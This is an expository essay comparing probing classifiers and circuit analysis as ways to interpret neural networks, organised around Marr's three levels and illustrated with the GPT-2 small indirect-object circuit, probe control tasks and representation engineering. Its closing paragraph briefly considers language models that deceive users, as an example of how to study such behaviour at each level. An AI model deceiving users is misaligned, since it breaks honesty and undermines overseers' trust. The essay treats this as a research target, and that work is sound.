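# Marr's Levels, Probing and Circuit Analysis: Rival Explanations of Neural Networks or Parts of One?

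## Marr's levels, probing classifiers and circuits

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. The network converts the input into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them arithmetically, layer by layer, to produce the output. Anyone with access to the network can inspect these numbers, but they aren't labelled with what they represent. Probing and circuit analysis are two ways to interpret them. In probing, a researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. In circuit analysis, a researcher alters parts of the network to find out which of them produce a given behaviour, and by what procedure.

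Researchers dispute how probing and circuit analysis relate, and much of the debate uses terms from the British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980), who distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) both apply his levels to artificial networks, but writers disagree about which method belongs to which level.

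A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a competent model assigns "Juana" a much higher probability than "Kristi". Juana is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

### Marr's three levels

Marr developed the levels after his own earlier work disappointed him. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory device for learning motor skills, but he later reflected that even if the theory was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. Similarly, discovering a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would not explain why such a cell exists or how to build one. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his posthumous book *Vision*,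 Marr (1982) concluded that neuroscience lacked an analysis of the problems the brain was solving.

Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels, with mechanisms separate from the hardware that realises them. *Vision*, published a few years later, has three. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, traced the idea to his earlier work on the fly's visual system, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing the level of behaviour with one of computation.

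Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the top is the level of computational theory, which states what the device does and why. The register adds: it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, (3, 4) to 7 for instance, and this holds whatever notation it uses. The "why" comes from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles and paying for each makes no difference either, and a refund cancels a purchase. Multiplication would fail at once, because a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero. Marr held that these conditions define addition. (Strictly they leave some room: a register that rolled over to zero at 100 dollars would satisfy them too.)

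The middle level covers representation and algorithm. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, along with a specification of how the system does this. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. An algorithm is the procedure that turns the input representation into the output representation. For a cash register that uses Arabic numerals, it might be the schoolbook method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9.

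Notation and procedure belong in one level because a procedure makes sense only once the notation is fixed. To add 37 and 5 in Arabic numerals, one adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In binary, the sum is 100101 + 101, and one carries when a column exceeds 1. In Roman numerals, the sum is XXXVII + V, and there are no columns to carry between, so one pools the symbols, trades two Vs for an X and rewrites the result as XLII. "Carry when the sum exceeds 9" is thus a procedure for decimal digits only. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, draw the boundary in the same place. They include the fact that the register's inputs stand for numbers in the computational description, and they put the choice among Arabic, Roman and binary numerals at the middle level.

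Marr pointed out that a fixed notation usually permits several algorithms, some faster and others more tolerant of error. The available hardware may affect which one is chosen.

The lowest level, implementation, describes how physical hardware realises the representation and the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as a cash register built from transistors. Marr thought the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so some facts need an explanation at only one or two of them.

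Marr thought that recordings from neurons are mainly evidence about implementation. They can also help to identify representations, but he urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from them. He considered mistakes better evidence of which algorithm a system uses, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Experiments on human perception persuaded him and Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision, though the computational theory behind it was unaffected.

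The mango sentence can also be described at each level. At the computational level, the function is to return the name that occurs only once. The model computes this function because it learned to predict text that people wrote, and people seldom write that Kristi gave a mango to Kristi. At the algorithmic level, the network could use either of two notations, recording the repeated name as a name ("Kristi") or as a position ("the second person listed"). The procedure would be "ignore every Kristi" in the first case and "ignore whoever is second in the list" in the second, and both yield "Juana". At the implementation level, an explanation names the parts of the network that carry out the procedure. He and colleagues sort claims about a model's grammar in the same way. They class the claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically as computational, the claim that it first locates the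 subject and then works out the subject's number as algorithmic, and the claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the number as implementational.

### How a probe works

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each of its 12 layers reads these numbers and adds to them. A layer contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Information moves only forwards through the text, so the activations at "mango" cannot depend on who gives the mango away.

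Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations at the final word, "to", contain the place of the repeated name. She writes several thousand sentences on the pattern of the example, varying the names and objects. In half of them the person listed first does the giving, and in the other half the person listed second. She runs each sentence through the network, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and saves the 768 numbers at "to" after, say, the ninth layer. Call this list *h*. Its label *y* is 1 if the repeated name stood second and 0 if it stood first. A linear probe then computes

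p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where *w* is a list of 768 weights, *b* is a single number, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probability is high for the examples labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0.

The score is the share of correct predictions on sentences not used in training, preferably with names that were not in the training data either. Guessing would score 50%. The researcher can repeat the test at every layer and every word, though for this sentence the architecture already determines some of the results. At "mango" the probe can do no better than chance, because the giver has not yet appeared. At "to", a score well above chance means that some attention head has moved the information there, since the word "to" is the same in every sentence. Researchers have used such comparisons across layers to support broad claims.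 One that Davies and Khakzar describe is the "pipeline hypothesis", which says that the language model BERT handles surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. Researchers based it on the layers at which probes succeeded on different linguistic tasks.

How to interpret a probe's score depends on how powerful the probe is. A linear probe can find only information that lies along a direction in the activations. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, can also find information encoded in more complex ways, and networks may well store some properties that way. But a flexible probe with enough training data can learn the task itself, and then the score reflects the probe more than the network. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme case, in which a large language model writes captions from the output of a frozen image network. Formally, the language model is a probe, but nobody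 would conclude that the image network can write captions.

A high probe score shows that a variable is decodable, but not that the network uses it, because a probe never changes anything in the network's run.

### Ablation and activation patching

Circuit analysis does change the run, so it requires a measure of the effect. A language model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For the mango sentence, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Juana" minus the logit of "Kristi". A difference of zero means the two names are equally likely, and a difference of 3.56 means Juana is about 35 times as likely as Kristi.

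Ablation removes a component to see what depends on it. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who introduced the IOI task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had three different names, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Pedro gave it to". Averaging over these sentences keeps what they have in common, such as the positions of the names, but removes the particular names and the fact that one of them recurs in the original sentence. Resample ablation instead uses the component's activation from a single other sentence.

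Activation patching also puts in an activation from another run, but the experimenter chooses that run to differ in one respect. For example, the experimenter runs the network on "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to", for which the right answer is "Kristi", and saves the output of one attention head. The experimenter then runs the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's own, while the rest of the network runs as usual. If the logit difference falls or changes sign, the head's output carries information about who is giving, and the later layers respond to it. If the logit difference doesn't change, either the head does not matter here or another part of the network compensates for it.

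A patched head can affect the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate these effects. It sends the patched activation only along chosen routes, such as from one head straight to the logits, and keeps the other heads' activations as they were on the original sentence.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, used these tools to search for the components that perform the task in GPT-2 small. Across 100,000 test sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. All the names were single tokens, and we assume here that "Juana" and "Kristi" are too.

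Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching from every head to the logits, they found three heads in the late layers that strongly favour the right name, which they called Name Mover Heads. At "to", these heads attend mostly to the earlier "Juana" and copy what they attend to. When given a name, they put it among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, lower the score of whatever name they attend to.

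Four heads in the middle layers, the S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), steer the Name Movers' attention away from the first "Kristi" and towards "Juana". A head sets its attention by matching a "query", computed at its own position, against "keys" computed at earlier positions, and patching the routes into the Name Movers' queries revealed these four heads. At "to", the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Kristi" and output two signals, the name itself and the position where it first appeared. The position signal has the greater effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, paraphrase it as an instruction not to attend to the name in first, or second, position.

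The heads that detect the repetition act one step earlier, at the second "Kristi". Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "Kristi" to the first, and the researchers hypothesize that they copy its position. Induction Heads reach a similar result indirectly. Previous Token Heads have already written information about "Kristi" onto the next word, "found", and the Induction Heads match the second "Kristi" to that information. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads pass on position. Patching in outputs from sentences with the position changed did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much.

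Together, the heads carry out a three-step procedure: they find the names, suppress the one that occurs twice, and copy the one that remains. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The researchers did not expect the seventh class, the Backup Name Movers. When they ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

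Wang and colleagues judge their account by three standards, using *F* for the mean logit difference, *M* for the whole model and *C* for the circuit, with everything outside it mean-ablated. The first, faithfulness, requires *F(C)* to be close to *F(M)*. The circuit reached 87% of the model's value, but this is less impressive than it sounds, since a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. The second, completeness, is harder to meet. It requires that removing any set *K* of the circuit's heads have the same result in the circuit as in the model, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. A circuit that omits a redundant second mechanism fails this test, because removing the first mechanism disables the circuit but not the model. Random choices of *K* and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up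 to 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The third, minimality, requires every head to contribute something. Every head did, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The account also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition, then repeating the right name should cause more mistakes. With a sentence such as "Juana had a good day" inserted before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver had no such effect.

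Other methods have since found much the same components. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) split the activations into many separate features and found some that correspond to the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition Heads, the Induction Heads and the Previous Token Heads. But the original account leaves a lot out. It did not analyse the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each sentence separately and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two clusters according to the order of the names. When the recipient comes second, one of the Name Movers responds to a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes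 first, as Juana does, the same head receives different and more general cues about sentence structure.

The three-step account has most trouble explaining the model's mistakes, which is where Marr would have looked. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran the published circuit on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and on sentences it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the correct answers but only 15.2% of the errors; on the other errors, the circuit gave the right name. (Under resample ablation the figures were 91.2% and 40.6%, so the verdict on a circuit depends partly on the ablation method.) Restoring omitted heads at 63 positions raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% on fresh sentences, with almost no loss of agreement elsewhere. The restored heads carried information about the object, among other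 things. Replacing that information with what the heads would carry for the word "snack" turned 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors back into right answers. The procedure "find the names, suppress the repeated one, copy the other" describes how the model usually succeeds, but it doesn't mention the object, so the network evidently does something more.

For the mango sentence, a probe can show that the activations at "to" distinguish whether the first or the second name is repeated. Ablation and patching can show that certain heads, in a certain order, make the model answer "Juana". But the circuit account also includes a claim about representation, that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the repeated name's position more than the name itself, and Wang and colleagues found this by patching, without training a probe. What does each method's result explain, and does either method need the other?

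## The view that the two methods compete

Some researchers give priority to either probing or circuit analysis, but few say outright that the two are rivals. Some who favour circuits hold that a probe's score explains nothing until an experiment has shown causation, while some who favour representations hold that tracing circuits is the wrong way to understand a large network. Taken to its extreme, either claim would imply that the other method is unnecessary.

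### Does the probe do the work itself?

The case against probing starts from the risk that the probe has learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed ELMo, a language network from 2018 that gives each word a list of numbers depending on the words around it. The probe had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Alongside this task they built a control task, for which they drew a tag at random for every word in the vocabulary. The word then kept that tag wherever it appeared, so if "mango" drew "past-tense verb", every "mango" counted as a past-tense verb. Nothing ELMo knows about grammar helps with such labels. A probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores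 selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but much more able to memorise. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the nonlinear probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Reducing the nonlinear part-of-speech probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

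Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang attributed this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and rely on its identity. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, and rejected an older comparison to thermometers.

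The control task rests on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Yet the same linear probe scored about six points lower on the control when it read the second layer, so control accuracy depends partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem with a method that prompts the language model for the tags. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, instead penalises the probe's complexity by counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that memorises a lot needs more bits.

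Still, researchers can check whether a probe has simply learned the task, and many do. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined small networks that had learned to track whether a running count is odd or even (its parity). Probes for parity were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early activations worked more often, so a probe could have made its predictions just by detecting how far along the reasoning each activation came from. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls. Critics can't reasonably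 claim that a probe has simply learned the task if it passes tests like these, though they may have other objections.

### How much information do activations contain?

One such objection concerns what a probe measures in the first place. People often describe probing as finding out how much information a network encodes about some property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this description literally. Let *T* be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and *R* the activations. The entropy *H(T)* is one's uncertainty about *T*, in bits, before looking at the activations, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty left afterwards. The information that *R* carries about *T* is the difference, known as mutual information:

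I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A probe's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can build, however complex. They saw no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also asked why anyone should penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

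They then proved that the answer is known in advance, because *I(T; R)* must equal *I(T; S)*, where *S* is the sentence. The proof assumes that the network never gives two different sentences the same activations. This is a mild assumption if one ignores rounding, because there are vastly more possible lists of real numbers than sentences. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so *I(T; S)* ≥ *I(T; R)*. Under the assumption, some function turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying that function is also processing, so *I(T; R)* ≥ *I(T; S)*.

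BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the printed sentence does. The same is true of any network that satisfies the assumption, including an untrained one with random weights, so we cannot distinguish a network that has learned grammar from one that hasn't by asking how much information it encodes.

Actual probes give different scores for different representations, so they must be measuring something else. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, across eleven languages. In English, BERT reduced uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. But BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits and fastText left 0.23, which would be impossible with perfect probes because the word can also be identified from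 BERT's activations. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. They recommended that the field work out how to measure "ease of extraction" instead of asking how much information is there.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the theorem and denied that it undermines probing. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the document's topic, because mutual information ignores the labour of decryption. Yet anyone who wants to know the topic would rather have the plain text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measured usable information, which is defined relative to a family of probes *V*:

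I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where *H_V* is the uncertainty left by the best probe in the family. If *V* contains every possible function, this is mutual information again. If *V* contains only linear probes, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. The researchers used the measure to return to ELMo's two layers, this time counting only what the word's identity did not already reveal. The first layer still came out ahead on coarse part-of-speech tags, but by 0.02 bits instead of 0.04.

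This seems a good answer to the theorem, but it makes a probing result depend on which family of probes the researcher picks, and the network's later layers may not belong to that family. Those layers may be unable to use information that a linear probe easily extracts, or may simply not use it, as some experiments have found.

### Which results count as mechanistic?

Circuit researchers usually call their field mechanistic interpretability, and some definitions of the term exclude probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term. The narrowest requires causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's intermediate activations, so it excludes work, such as probing, that only correlates activations with properties of the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,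 also require explanations to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, and they distinguish the field from "concept-based" interpretability. They add that work outside the definition can still be useful. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that after identifying an internal component, researchers must still demonstrate that it has a causal role in the behaviour.

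All of them claim that a probe alone does not give a mechanistic explanation, but none claims that a circuit makes the probe's finding redundant. The strictest definitions would also exclude many circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers require a complete causal path from input to output, a standard that most early work in the field fails. The discovery of induction heads, for example, described only one component of such a path. In practice, the boundary is loose. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, observes that probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability, but that researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method.

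### Populations instead of circuits

The opposite claim of priority comes from a dispute in neuroscience. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by the connections between particular neurons, and proponents of the Sherringtonian view hope to explain thought in the same way. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space and explains thought by how that point moves.

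Suppose a monkey has to judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons that detect motion send signals to other neurons, which add them up until the total reaches a threshold. Hopfieldians object that many of the neurons in the second group don't individually show this adding up, although their combined activity does. They accept that wiring helps explain why the population behaves as it does, but deny that neuron-to-neuron wiring belongs in the primary explanation of the decision.

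Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied this contrast to artificial networks. They identified circuit analysis with the Sherringtonian view and proposed a Hopfieldian alternative that explains networks in terms of representations, which are patterns across many neurons. They gave each approach its own version of Marr's middle and lowest levels, rather than placing representations at the middle level and circuits at the lowest. In circuit analysis, neurons and circuits implement an algorithm made up of connections between nodes. In representation engineering, the activity of whole populations of neurons implements an algorithm made up of representational spaces. If Zou, Phan and colleagues are right, the two approaches answer the same questions differently, and no one in this literature comes much closer to describing them as rivals.

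Their basic method resembles probing. To find a concept such as truthfulness, they give the model many statements that differ in how true they are, with a prompt asking how truthful each one is. They record the activations and find the direction along which these vary most, usually without labels. The reading for a new activation is its position along this direction. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat model, answers chosen using these readings were right up to 69.8% of the time when the researchers selected the layer on separate validation data. Ordinary prompting was right 29.9% of the time, and a better prompting method 59.2%.

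Representation engineering also includes control, which means changing a model's activations to alter what it does. Zou and colleagues, for instance, used it to make a model behave more honestly. So the complaint that probing involves no intervention applies only to the reading half of the programme.

Their theoretical argument against circuits is weaker. They doubt that circuits could fully explain a neural network "even in principle", and their main evidence is robustness. In networks where each layer adds to a running total, as in GPT-2's residual stream, researchers have removed entire layers with surprisingly little damage. Zou and colleagues consider this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But GPT-2 small also withstood the removal of its Name Mover Heads, and Wang and colleagues explained why by finding the backup heads that took over. In that case, a larger circuit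 explained the robustness. It is an open question whether the same approach will work when whole layers are missing, and the resulting explanation may be too complicated to be useful. In their appendix, Zou and colleagues retreat to this position. They concede that representations can in principle be derived from interactions among neurons, and argue only that this is not necessarily a useful way to study them. They also recommend research on both approaches.

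### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, later put the case more bluntly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't forecast by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation would also have to omit rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

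The circuit for the mango sentence supports the point about rare cases, since it reproduced far fewer of GPT-2 small's errors than of its correct answers. But a direction for honesty is also a short description, and it would presumably omit rare cases too. The argument therefore counts against any brief explanation of a large network. To favour representations over circuits, Hendrycks and Hiscott need the further premise that brief descriptions of representations lose less of what matters.

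As evidence, they list five disappointments: pictures of what single neurons respond to, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output), an apparent pattern in a BERT neuron that vanished on new data, a circuit analysis of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, few of them active at once. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

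Only the Chinchilla study is clearly circuit analysis, and it is a fair example. It took months, and the components it identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. But Saphra and Wiegreffe say that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, and they class sparse autoencoders as unsupervised probes. If that is right, one of the main failures on the list belongs at least as much to the study of representations.

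Williams and colleagues, responding to the essay later in 2025, rejected its charge that the field is reductionist. In biology, a mechanism can consist of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is more truly mechanistic than the others. A mechanism in a network could likewise have population-wide patterns as its parts. This seems right, and it removes much of the supposed conflict, since a researcher could trace causes between representations without going down to single neurons. But it doesn't answer the essay's practical complaint. Hendrycks and Hiscott ask researchers to spend less on circuits, though not to abandon them, and to plan as though the work will fail. Whether that advice is sound depends on the results of circuit research.

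### Two research communities

Part of the quarrel is between two communities that, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, came to study language models separately. Specialists in natural language processing were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside networks by 2016, often using probes, and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. Olah and others at OpenAI began their work on circuits in image networks in 2020 and turned to language in 2021, after several of them had moved to Anthropic. Many who joined them came from outside the field, often because they feared that AI threatened human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, where many of the language specialists never saw it.

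Once both groups were studying language models, they differed more in their habits than in their methods. The newcomers trained linear probes, and the language specialists had been running causal interventions for years. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading circuit researcher, classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not class the paper he credited with inventing it that way. Others had applied the technique to neural networks before that paper. The guide distinguished the field by its culture and "research taste". Language specialists complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools, though many have since adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that students and funders like the word.

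Researchers aren't divided socially along the same lines as their methods. *Representation Engineering* is the leading statement of the case for representations over circuits. When it appeared in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote a standard review of probing, complained that it ignored about five years of earlier research.

### What a real rivalry would require

Claims of priority do not make two methods rivals. For that, one account would have to leave the other nothing to explain.

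A defender of circuits would have to explain, without mentioning what any signal in the circuit stands for, why GPT-2 small answers "Juana". Wang and colleagues instead rely on the claim that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on a position. Without that claim, one could list the 26 heads and calculate their outputs, but could not explain why changing the position of the repeated name disrupts the answer much more than changing the name itself.

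A defender of representations would have to show that, once we know which pattern of activity carries the position, learning which heads write and read that pattern doesn't improve any prediction about the model. GPT-2 small is already a difficult case, because only the backup heads explain why it still works without its Name Movers.

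## The view that they answer two questions within Marr's framework

Many researchers think probing and circuit analysis may be complementary, because each method seems to answer a question that the other leaves open. They use Marr's levels to define the two questions, but they agree far less about which level each method belongs to.

### Semantic and algorithmic interpretation

Davies and Khakzar think the study of neural networks is ready for the same change that psychology went through in the 1960s. In the 1950s most academic psychologists were behaviourists, who explained what people do by stimulus and response and saw no need to mention mental states. Behaviourism could not account for how people learn a language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and in the 1960s the new cognitive sciences turned to mental representations and the processes that operate on them. Davies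 and Khakzar liken saliency maps to behaviourism, since a saliency map relates a network's output to its input and leaves out everything in between.

They divide the study of Marr's middle level into two questions. The first, "semantic interpretation", is what properties of the input a network represents and how those representations contribute to its behaviour. The second, "algorithmic interpretation", is what operations the network performs on the representations and what algorithm those operations make up. Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to study the first question, and search for circuits to study the second.

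In the mango sentence, the semantic question is whether the network records the repeated name as "Kristi" or as "the second person listed". The algorithmic question is what the network does with that record. A network could track the repeated name's position to avoid the name, as GPT-2 small does, or to produce it again, so finding the record does not show how the network uses it.

The semantic question covers what the network uses as well as what it encodes, so a probe alone can't answer it. Davies and Khakzar describe one remedy, causal probing, in which researchers alter the information a probe has found and check whether the network's output changes. Researchers therefore intervene on the network to answer both the semantic and the algorithmic question, so the distinction between the two is not the same as that between observing and intervening.

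Davies and Khakzar also argue that we learn almost nothing from applying Marr's levels to a trained network until someone has interpreted it. Earlier writers had applied the levels to the training process. For a system that learns which actions earn the most reward, the computational level was the task of maximising reward, the algorithmic level was the learning algorithm, and the implementation level was the choice of architecture and settings. This may help an engineer design such a system, but it leaves out what the network has learned. Without an interpretation, someone applying the levels to the trained network can say only that its representations are its activations and its algorithm is the arithmetic that turns input into output, which is true of every network.

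Millière and Buckner (2024) make a similar point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. In principle, one could write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but this would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. In the same way, an engineer could measure every voltage in a cash register and still be unable to tell that it carries digits when it adds, because she does not yet know which voltages represent which digits.

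This argument seems right, and it applies equally to a list of heads that doesn't specify what information they pass to one another. Circuit research reaches Marr's middle level only when it includes some semantic interpretation.

### Shared weaknesses

Davies and Khakzar list largely parallel assumptions behind probing and circuit analysis. Both methods require the researcher to choose a unit of analysis. In probing, this can be single neurons, linear directions or more complex patterns. In circuit analysis, it is what the researcher counts as the smallest component. A study that treats attention heads as the smallest components will miss whatever the MLPs do, as the original account of indirect object identification did.

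Both also require researchers to choose what content to look for. Someone who trains a probe must first name the property it will predict, and may never think of the property that matters most in the network. Early probing studies tested for parts of speech and syntactic relations because linguists and engineers already used those categories. Davies and Khakzar see no particular reason to expect these to be the most important categories inside a language model, and warn that people readily attribute human ways of thinking to systems that produce language.

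They claim that circuit researchers had so far needed a full description of an algorithm before finding it in a real language model. This is too strong, because Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found backup heads they had not expected. But they had to choose the task, the sentences and the measure of success in advance, and a circuit can explain only the behaviour those choices define.

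Newer methods require fewer decisions beforehand but more interpretation afterwards. A sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of properties to look for, but a person or another language model then has to work out what each feature means, and repeat the work for every new autoencoder. Circuit research has moved in the same direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a survey, describes attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. People had to label and group the features by hand to make the graph readable, and the method works only for some prompts because many features are hard to interpret.

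Several explanations may also fit the same experiment equally well, which Davies and Khakzar call the Rashomon effect. If removing information about property A harms a model's output as much as removing information about property B, the experiment cannot show which property the model relied on. Similarly, patching can show that some part of the network contributes to a behaviour, but it cannot rule out that other parts contribute just as much. In some cases, knocking out randomly chosen circuits has had about the same effect as knocking out the circuit that researchers had identified.

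The lists differ in one important way. Ordinary probing cannot distinguish correlation from causation, but circuit analysis does not have this weakness because its experiments are interventions. This supports the idea that the methods are complementary, since circuit experiments can provide evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. Combining the methods does not remove the weaknesses they share. A researcher who wrongly believes that a model tracks repeated names will probe for repeated names and design her patching experiments around them, so agreement between the results may reflect her choice of categories.

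### What each level contributes

The usual argument for studying a system at several levels comes from Bechtel and Shagrir, who hold that each of Marr's levels contributes something to an explanation that the others do not. He et al. build their framework on this argument. A researcher who is wrong about which problem the system solves may misinterpret everything she finds inside it. An account of the representation and algorithm would apply to any hardware that follows the same procedure. Knowing which physical parts carry out the steps lets experimenters intervene on those parts and rule out algorithms the parts could not carry out.

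He and his colleagues illustrate the division with deception by language models. At the computational level, researchers would have to define deception for a machine and establish when a model deceives. At the middle level, they would look for activations that separate deceptive answers from honest ones, and ask whether one algorithm or several produce the various cases. At the implementation level, they would trace the circuits that contribute to the behaviour, such as any that track what the user believes. He and his colleagues complain that most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and paid little attention to the computational level.

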